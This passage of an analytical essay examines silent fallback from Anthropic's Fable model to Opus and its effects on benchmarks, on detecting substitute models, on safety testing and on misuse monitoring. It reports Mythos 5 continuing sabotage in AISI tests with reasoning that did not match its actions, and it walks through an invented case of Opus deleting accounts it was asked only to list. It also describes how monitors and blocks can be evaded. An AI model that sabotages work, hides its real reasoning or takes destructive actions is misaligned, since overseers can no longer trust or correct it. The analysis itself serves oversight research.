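The combined score shows what a customer with fallback turned on can expect, while the score on tasks without a switch comes closer to showing what Fable itself can do. But those tasks aren't a fair sample of the whole test, because they leave out the tasks the classifiers flagged. Agents' Last Exam dealt with this by comparing the models on the same subset, where Fable scored 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%.

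An overall score can also hide a large effect in one subject. The way Vals AI treated refusals changed its main index by less than a quarter of a point, but it moved Fable from second place to 94th on the science test GPQA Diamond.

If Anthropic adjusts a classifier, these scores can change although both models stay the same. Suppose Fable would answer 95% of any group of questions on a science test correctly, and Opus 85%. If the classifier sends 40% of the questions to Opus, the pair scores 91%. If a narrower classifier sends 6%, the score rises to 94.4%. A tester who counted refusals as failures would see a jump from 57% to about 89%. A reader who knew only the model's name might think Anthropic had improved the model.

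Switching to another model may have lowered Fable's test results after it returned in July with a broader cyber classifier. AInauten, a news aggregator, reports that Fable scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway benchmark than in June, with the largest losses on tasks about monitoring running software. The report doesn't establish that the classifier caused the drop. Finding out would require repeating the test and recording every switch.

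Safety scores can change for the same reason. With a narrower biology classifier, Fable handles more conversations and Opus fewer, which changes the mix of models that Anthropic's risk assessment describes.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

Inspect relies on Anthropic to report truthfully which model answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on providers that secretly use cheaper models, explains that customers have trouble checking such reports because they see only the text. It also points out that a dishonest provider could mix answers from the cheaper and advertised models at random, or recognise benchmark questions and give those to the advertised model.

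*API-TAIL* (2026), from researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a statistical test for this kind of substitution. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model. They send the provider a batch of prompts, typically 200, and use the copy to calculate how surprising each answer is.

The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the copy assigned to it, so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. The copy also gives the total surprisal to expect from its own writing and how much that total should vary. For each answer, the tester calculates:

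*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the expected total calculated from the copy is 80, with a standard deviation of 10, an answer with a total of 115 has a *z* of 3.5. A score this high is rare when the advertised model wrote the answer.

Honest providers can also produce unusual text because they use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's *z* scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A changed setting tends to shift the whole batch, while a substitute model that answers a few prompts leaves a few odd answers.

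To decide how many odd answers are too many, the researchers simulated honest providers with 16 to 19 configurations in each experiment. For each configuration, they found the count that an honest provider would exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold.

The researchers then tested 26 services that appeared to run two open models as advertised. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute wrote a random 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, with a median of 99%. The three weaker results all involved the previous version of the same model. In one of them, the test never detected a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers, even with 400 prompts. This is a serious weakness because safety fallbacks often go to an older model from the same family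 as the requested one.

Outsiders can't apply the test to Claude or to OpenAI's closed models because they don't have the weights. A government body with access to them could, but it would need to choose its prompts differently because a safety switch depends on the message, whereas the researchers assumed random substitution. If a provider silently switched 0.03% of requests, a batch of 200 typical prompts would include a switched one only about 6% of the time.

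A tester could instead make virology questions a quarter of the batch. If the provider switched models for all of them, the substitution rate would be 25%, which the test usually detects. Using only virology questions might work less well, because the substitute would write every answer and the temperature adjustment could hide some of the difference. The researchers didn't test that case.

A positive result would suggest that another model wrote some of the answers, but it wouldn't show why the provider switched models, which might be to protect the public or to save money. The test would also be poor at detecting a limit like the hidden one on Fable's help with AI development. An invisible instruction was one possible way to impose that limit, and the test is designed to treat a provider's default instructions as legitimate.

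*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also discusses trusted hardware, which could prove which model ran. Providers would have to adopt it, and those that conceal which model they run have the least reason to do so.

### Is it enough to test each model separately?

Anthropic only needs to show that Fable and Opus are each safe if neither model would ever give a certain kind of help, whatever came earlier in the conversation. Every answer comes from one of the two, so if neither would ever explain how to make a nerve agent, no sequence of switches could produce the explanation.

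Safety tests measure how often a model fails on a chosen set of conversations. When a system switches between two models, its failure rate depends on which model gets which request, so it can't be calculated from the two models' separate rates alone. Suppose both models are given the same ten requests, and model A fails only on the first and model B only on the second. Each has a failure rate of 10%. A classifier that sends the first request to A and the second to B produces two failures, or 20%, while one that sends the first to B and the second to A produces none.

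When an assistant switches between models, its refusal rate depends on which requests go to each model. In Anthropic's tests of malicious coding requests, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% and Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%. If Opus answered a random 5% of these requests, the two models together would refuse about 90.5%. In practice, the classifiers look for this kind of request and send it to Opus, so the real rate is probably higher, but measuring it would require testing the two models together.

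Testing each model separately can also miss problems that arise when one model continues a conversation another began. In AISI's sabotage tests, Mythos 5 never started sabotage but continued it more often than Opus 4.8 did. AISI later found that Opus 5 rarely continued it. Anthropic's main audit also found Mythos 5 more susceptible than Opus 4.8 to harmful turns that the investigator wrote in the model's voice. Separate test results are therefore a safer guide when a conversation moves from Fable to Opus than when it moves back.

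Two models can also cause harm together when each acts sensibly on the information it has. Suppose Fable concludes in its reasoning that a backup is damaged and decides to keep the original files, but doesn't tell the user. A message is then flagged, and the task switches to Opus, which can't read that reasoning. Opus finds the backup, assumes it works and deletes the originals to free up space. This might not have happened if either model had done the whole task, because Fable would have kept the files and Opus might have checked the backup.

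The best argument for testing models separately is that it takes fewer resources than testing every possible switch. Claude's apps currently allow at least nine pairs of requested and receiving models, counting three versions of Fable and two of Opus as requested models. Anthropic would struggle to repeat a full audit of every pair after each change to a classifier. A shorter test could start the receiving model at the point where a flag interrupted a real task and score its next few answers. If those scores matched the model's usual results, its separate tests would be much better evidence of how it behaves after a switch.

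## Whether monitoring gets better or worse

Release tests can't cover every way a conversation might pass from Fable to Opus, so some problems will appear only in use. A switch changes what Anthropic can see when it monitors traffic for misuse, what developers can see when they check whether the software they built on Claude still works, and what users can see when they judge whether the answers are any good.

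### What Anthropic sees after a flag

Anthropic can record a flag whether the assistant refuses or switches to Opus, but switching may let it see more of what the user does next. After a refusal, the user may take the question to another company's model, or to an open model on their own computer, where Anthropic can't see the conversation. An answer from Opus gives them less reason to leave, and their later messages help show what they wanted. For example, after a flag over a memory error, a programmer will probably ask for a fix and a test, while an attacker may ask about somebody else's server. It is unclear how many people stay, so this advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

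A flagged conversation still needs monitoring after it switches to Opus. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, which involved distillation, included Fable or another Mythos-class model. The models below Fable were therefore clearly useful enough for serious operations. These cases don't show that Fable's classifiers kept attackers away, because Fable was on sale for only about two months of that period and Anthropic picked the most notable cases.

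A flag helps a reviewer only if the system saves it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in which a setting meant for internal use stopped the filters from blocking anything and turned off their logging, so no reviewer received the flags. To find out what had happened, Anthropic had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn in the raw transcripts from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The lapse did not involve switching, but it shows how stored conversations can make up for lost flags.

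### Thirty days of stored conversations

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, on every platform that offers them. This changed little for people using Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention" arrangements, under which Anthropic normally doesn't keep their text.

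Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of the misuse that the retention rule is meant to catch, where the activity is spread over many requests. A single request to summarise a company's staff directory looks like office work, but it looks less like it alongside fifty others about the same company's passwords, backups and payment systems.

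By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and they can't alter the log of their access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or its safety systems have flagged it. Anthropic calls these exceptions rare, so presumably not every flag that causes a model switch exempts the text from deletion.

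After a switch, part of the conversation comes from a model this rule doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the versions of Fable and Mythos but no Opus model. Anthropic probably still keeps both parts of the conversation, because business customers set retention for a whole workspace (a separate area of their account), and under the standard policy a workspace with access to Fable can't have zero retention. Opus's answers in that workspace should follow the same setting.

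*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the rule kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its strongest models without keeping customers' text. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the system had entered public beta.

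With the new system, a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of the data and send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, though the classifiers still check every request and can cause a switch to another model.

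This still allows activity to be viewed across sessions, but leaves the human judgement to the customer. That should work well for stolen passwords or a rogue employee, because a bank, for example, knows better than Anthropic what its staff ought to be doing. It would work badly if the organisation itself were misusing the model, since the warning would go to the people it was about. Anthropic may also lose text it could use to improve its classifiers, which was one of its reasons for storing the text.

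Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its zero-retention agreements, so a flag can remain after the message that caused it is gone. A reviewer would see the flag but couldn't read the message to check whether the flag was correct.

### When the model judges its own conversation

Anthropic also needs to find harmful conversations that its classifiers didn't flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The model reports whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether the model refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

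The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the system still holds the results. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%, whereas having a separate safety model reread everything can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

According to the same article, Anthropic first trained the model on assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, which was given the full safety rules. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward assessments that had the right format, flag, category and refusal status, and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's. The researchers also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data to test whether the model could recognise a kind of harm it had not been trained on. It still caught more than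 80% of the fraud.

The researchers compared Fable 5's self-assessments with the flags of a stronger classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-assessments caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those it ranked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count harm that both missed. Because misuse is rare, even a 1% false positive rate would produce far too many false flags for people to read closely.

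Anthropic handles this by looking for clusters. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. This helps because a small account rarely gets several false flags by chance. If it has 20 harmless conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, it will get three or more on only about one day in a thousand. But a security tester's false flags aren't independent, because the same kind of work sets off each one, and a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags at the same 1% rate. The safety team therefore has to consider an organisation's size and line of work.

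The method has found misuse that other checks missed. In one case, it found that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

It is unclear which model judges a conversation shared by two models. Since the assessment follows each response, Fable may judge the conversation up to the switch and Opus from then on. If a classifier stopped Fable before it wrote anything, Opus would be the only judge.

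Switching from Fable to Opus 4.8 could weaken monitoring, because better models are better at judging whether a conversation is harmful. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Opus 4.8 might therefore miss a harmful pattern that Fable would have recognised, even though a classifier had already flagged the conversation. The classifier's flag would limit the damage if reviewers could see it next to Opus's assessment.

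*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a weakness that a switch could also help with. If someone has deceived a model into helping with an attack, the same deception may affect its judgement of the conversation. After a switch, Opus would be assessing replies that Fable wrote. But Opus would read the same deceptive messages, so it wouldn't be fully independent. Anthropic could test this by having both models assess the same shared conversations.

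### What a developer's log records

A response from Anthropic's API can show a switch in three places. The "model" field names the model that produced the response. A "fallback block" marks the point in the answer where one model took over from another. A list of attempts shows every model that ran and how many tokens it processed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the fallback block also includes the category of the flag. A developer who saves the whole response therefore shouldn't have to guess which classifier fired, though a tester using Inspect might.

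The three records don't always agree, as this table shows for a switch from Fable to Opus.

| What happened | Model field | Fallback block | List of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag before any output | Opus | At the start of the answer | Fable and Opus |
| Flag partway through a streamed answer | Fable, in the event that opens the stream | Where Opus takes over | Fable and Opus |
| Flag partway through an answer that isn't streamed | Opus | At the start of the answer | Fable and Opus |
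| Later turn under sticky routing | Opus | None | Opus only, marked as a fallback |

The list of attempts is the most reliable of the three, since it shows a fallback in every row. But it gives only the number of tokens, not the text. If a flag interrupts an answer that isn't streamed, the developer can see that Fable wrote, say, 600 tokens but can't read them.

Developers can also lose evidence of what Fable was about to do. When software sends a conversation back for the next turn, it has to leave out Fable's reasoning from the interrupted answer and any unfinished tool call. A developer who saves only this cleaned-up version loses that material, but can keep it by also saving the original response.

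Monitors that count errors miss refusals, because the API reports a refusal as a successful request. Suppose a company's software sends 10,000 requests in a day and the classifiers flag 400 of them. If Opus, the fallback model, answers 300 of those and is too busy for the other 100, those 100 requests end in refusals, but the measured error rate is still zero.

Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events, and to set an alert on the gap between the two totals. Here the gap would be 100. Sticky routing, which keeps a switched conversation on the fallback model, can hide this gap because each later turn adds a fallback answer without a new refusal. With 100 such turns, both totals would be 400 and the alert wouldn't go off. Developers can prevent this by counting sticky turns separately. They can identify these turns from the list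 of attempts, which includes a fallback model but not the requested one.

Developers who submit large jobs as a batch have a similar problem. The API marks a refused item as "succeeded", and automatic fallback isn't available for batches. A company that sends 5,000 documents to be summarized overnight could find all of them marked "succeeded" in the morning, even though some have no summary. It would have to find the refusals and resubmit those documents to another model.

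Subagents need their own records as well as their own fallback setting. The main conversation's log may show Fable running without interruption even when a subagent returned a refusal or an answer from Opus and Fable used it in its work. To trace this, the developer has to give every subagent call an identifier that links it to the main task.

### How a log can credit the wrong model

In this invented example, a company's maintenance assistant runs on Fable and streams its answers. For each answer, the company's software logs the model named in the event that opens the stream. An engineer asks the assistant to deal with old accounts on a server. Fable begins by writing that it will list the accounts nobody has used for a year. The cybersecurity classifier then flags the answer by mistake, and Opus 4.8 continues it. Opus issues a command that deletes the accounts instead of listing them.

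| Answer | What Fable did | What Opus did | Model in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Said it would list the accounts | Deleted them | Fable |
| Second | Nothing | Reported that the clean-up was finished | Opus |

The log wrongly lists Fable for the first answer because the stream had already opened under Fable's name when Opus took over. It correctly lists Opus for the second because sticky routing had chosen Opus before that stream opened. An engineer who trusts the log will conclude that Fable deleted the accounts and Opus only reported the deletion. The company might then stop using Fable for maintenance and give the work to Opus, even though Opus deleted the accounts.

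The software could also get the costs wrong. The main token counts in the response cover only the model that finished the answer, so the log would attribute Opus's tokens to Fable. The company could avoid both errors by waiting for the stream to end, taking the model names from the fallback block and the list of attempts, and recording which model issued each command.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

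Some monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, because a harmful plan may appear there first. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser, has more jargon and is harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, and Opus 4.8 is one of the earlier models, so switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 may make the rest of the conversation easier for a monitor to follow.

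This is an inference from a general comparison, not a measured effect of switching. After a switch, for instance, Opus might pick up Fable's vocabulary from the conversation. The comparison also doesn't cover Opus 5, which came out later and now receives Fable's flagged biology requests.

Even if Opus is easier to read, the important reasoning may be in Fable's part. If Fable chooses a bad plan on turn 10 and Opus carries it out on turn 30, a reviewer who wants to know why has to read Fable's denser text. Readable reasoning also isn't always truthful. When Mythos 5 continued sabotage in AISI's tests, its reasoning often didn't match what it did.

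A switch could also make an automated monitor less reliable if the monitor was tuned to one model's way of writing. It might raise more alarms after a switch only because Opus spells out doubts that Fable would have expressed in a few words. Anthropic could check for this by running the monitor on both models' reasoning about the same harmless tasks. Developers could not check as thoroughly, because the API gives them summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text.

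### What users can find out

A notice tells Claude's users that a classifier has intervened, which a silent switch would not. Without a notice, asking the assistant which model it is may not help. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models this question without a system prompt. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude, but not their tier or version.

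In ordinary chat apps, a model gets its name from the system prompt. After a switch, a user can therefore trust the model's answer about which model it is only if the system prompt names the receiving model. If a developer's system prompt still describes the assistant as Fable, Opus may well tell the user it is Fable. ChatGPT's disclosure in 2025 had the same weakness, because users had to ask which model was answering, and the answer was reliable only if OpenAI had given each model the right name.

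Users can't see self-assessment because it runs in the background, and neither the instruction nor the model's reply becomes part of the conversation. A chat without a notice may still have received a high-priority flag. The consequences can be serious, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, limit or suspend people it suspects of violations. Showing users the one-sentence reason for a flag might let them correct a misunderstanding, but it would also help people who misuse the model learn what Anthropic looks for.

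Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a company's own security team could review a series of innocent questions about malware that an employee asked Claude. The team may see sooner than Anthropic would that the questions were part of the job, but the employee may find attention from colleagues more uncomfortable than attention from strangers.

### A warning to the misuser

A misuser who sees the switch can tell that they have been noticed. Anthropic's work on self-assessment gives some evidence that this matters. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers used the method to block requests in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Each block showed attackers which request had triggered it, so they could adjust and try again. Anthropic therefore uses the method silently, so attackers don't learn that their conversations have been moved to the top of a reviewer's list.

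That result applies to any visible block, including a refusal, so it isn't an argument against switching specifically. A switch may even reveal less than a refusal, because misusers learn that one request was flagged but not that Anthropic may also be assessing what they go on to ask Opus. Silent monitoring can also act too late. If the flags aren't grouped until night, a capable model could help someone finish an exploit in the afternoon. It makes sense to use both, with a classifier to keep the strongest model from answering and silent assessment to learn how the account is being used overall.

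Anthropic could measure how much the warning harms monitoring by logging what each account does after a flag and comparing switches with refusals. People may leave, rephrase the request, carry on with Opus or turn to something harmless. Claude users who have turned off automatic switching see a pause instead, but they chose that setting and may differ from other users in other ways. A fairer test would assign switches and refusals at random for a few weeks. If serious misusers left just as often after a switch as after a refusal, the argument that switching helps Anthropic keep monitoring them would be much weaker.

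### Responsibility for a shared conversation

In the example of the deleted accounts, Fable proposed a safe first step, a classifier interrupted it by mistake, and Opus issued the command to delete the accounts instead. Any of the three could be seen as the cause. Opus might not have issued the command if it had started the task itself, and it would not have been involved without the false flag.

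Responsibility for the damage is easier to assign in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic built both models and the classifier and chose which model would take over, so it can't sensibly avoid responsibility by blaming one of them. Responsibility is easier to dispute in software built on the API, where the developer may have picked the receiving model and decided which commands it could run without approval. A customer that reviews its own safety warnings also takes on some of the responsibility.

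Engineers would need a better record to work out what to fix. It would have to include the exact versions of the models and classifier, when the flag came, the text Opus received and which model issued each command. They could then restore a copy of the server and rerun the task from the switch several times with each model, because a model can act differently from one run to the next. If Opus deleted the accounts in 12 of 20 runs and Fable in only one, the switch would have contributed to the damage. If both did so in about 12, the problem would more likely lie in the request or the earlier work.

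Neither company has all of this information. Anthropic knows which version of the classifier fired and can have access to Fable's full reasoning, while the developer knows what the commands did to the server. They would have to combine their records, but under its standard policy Anthropic normally deletes its copy of the conversation after 30 days. If nobody notices the deleted accounts are gone for six weeks, the developer's log may be the only record left.
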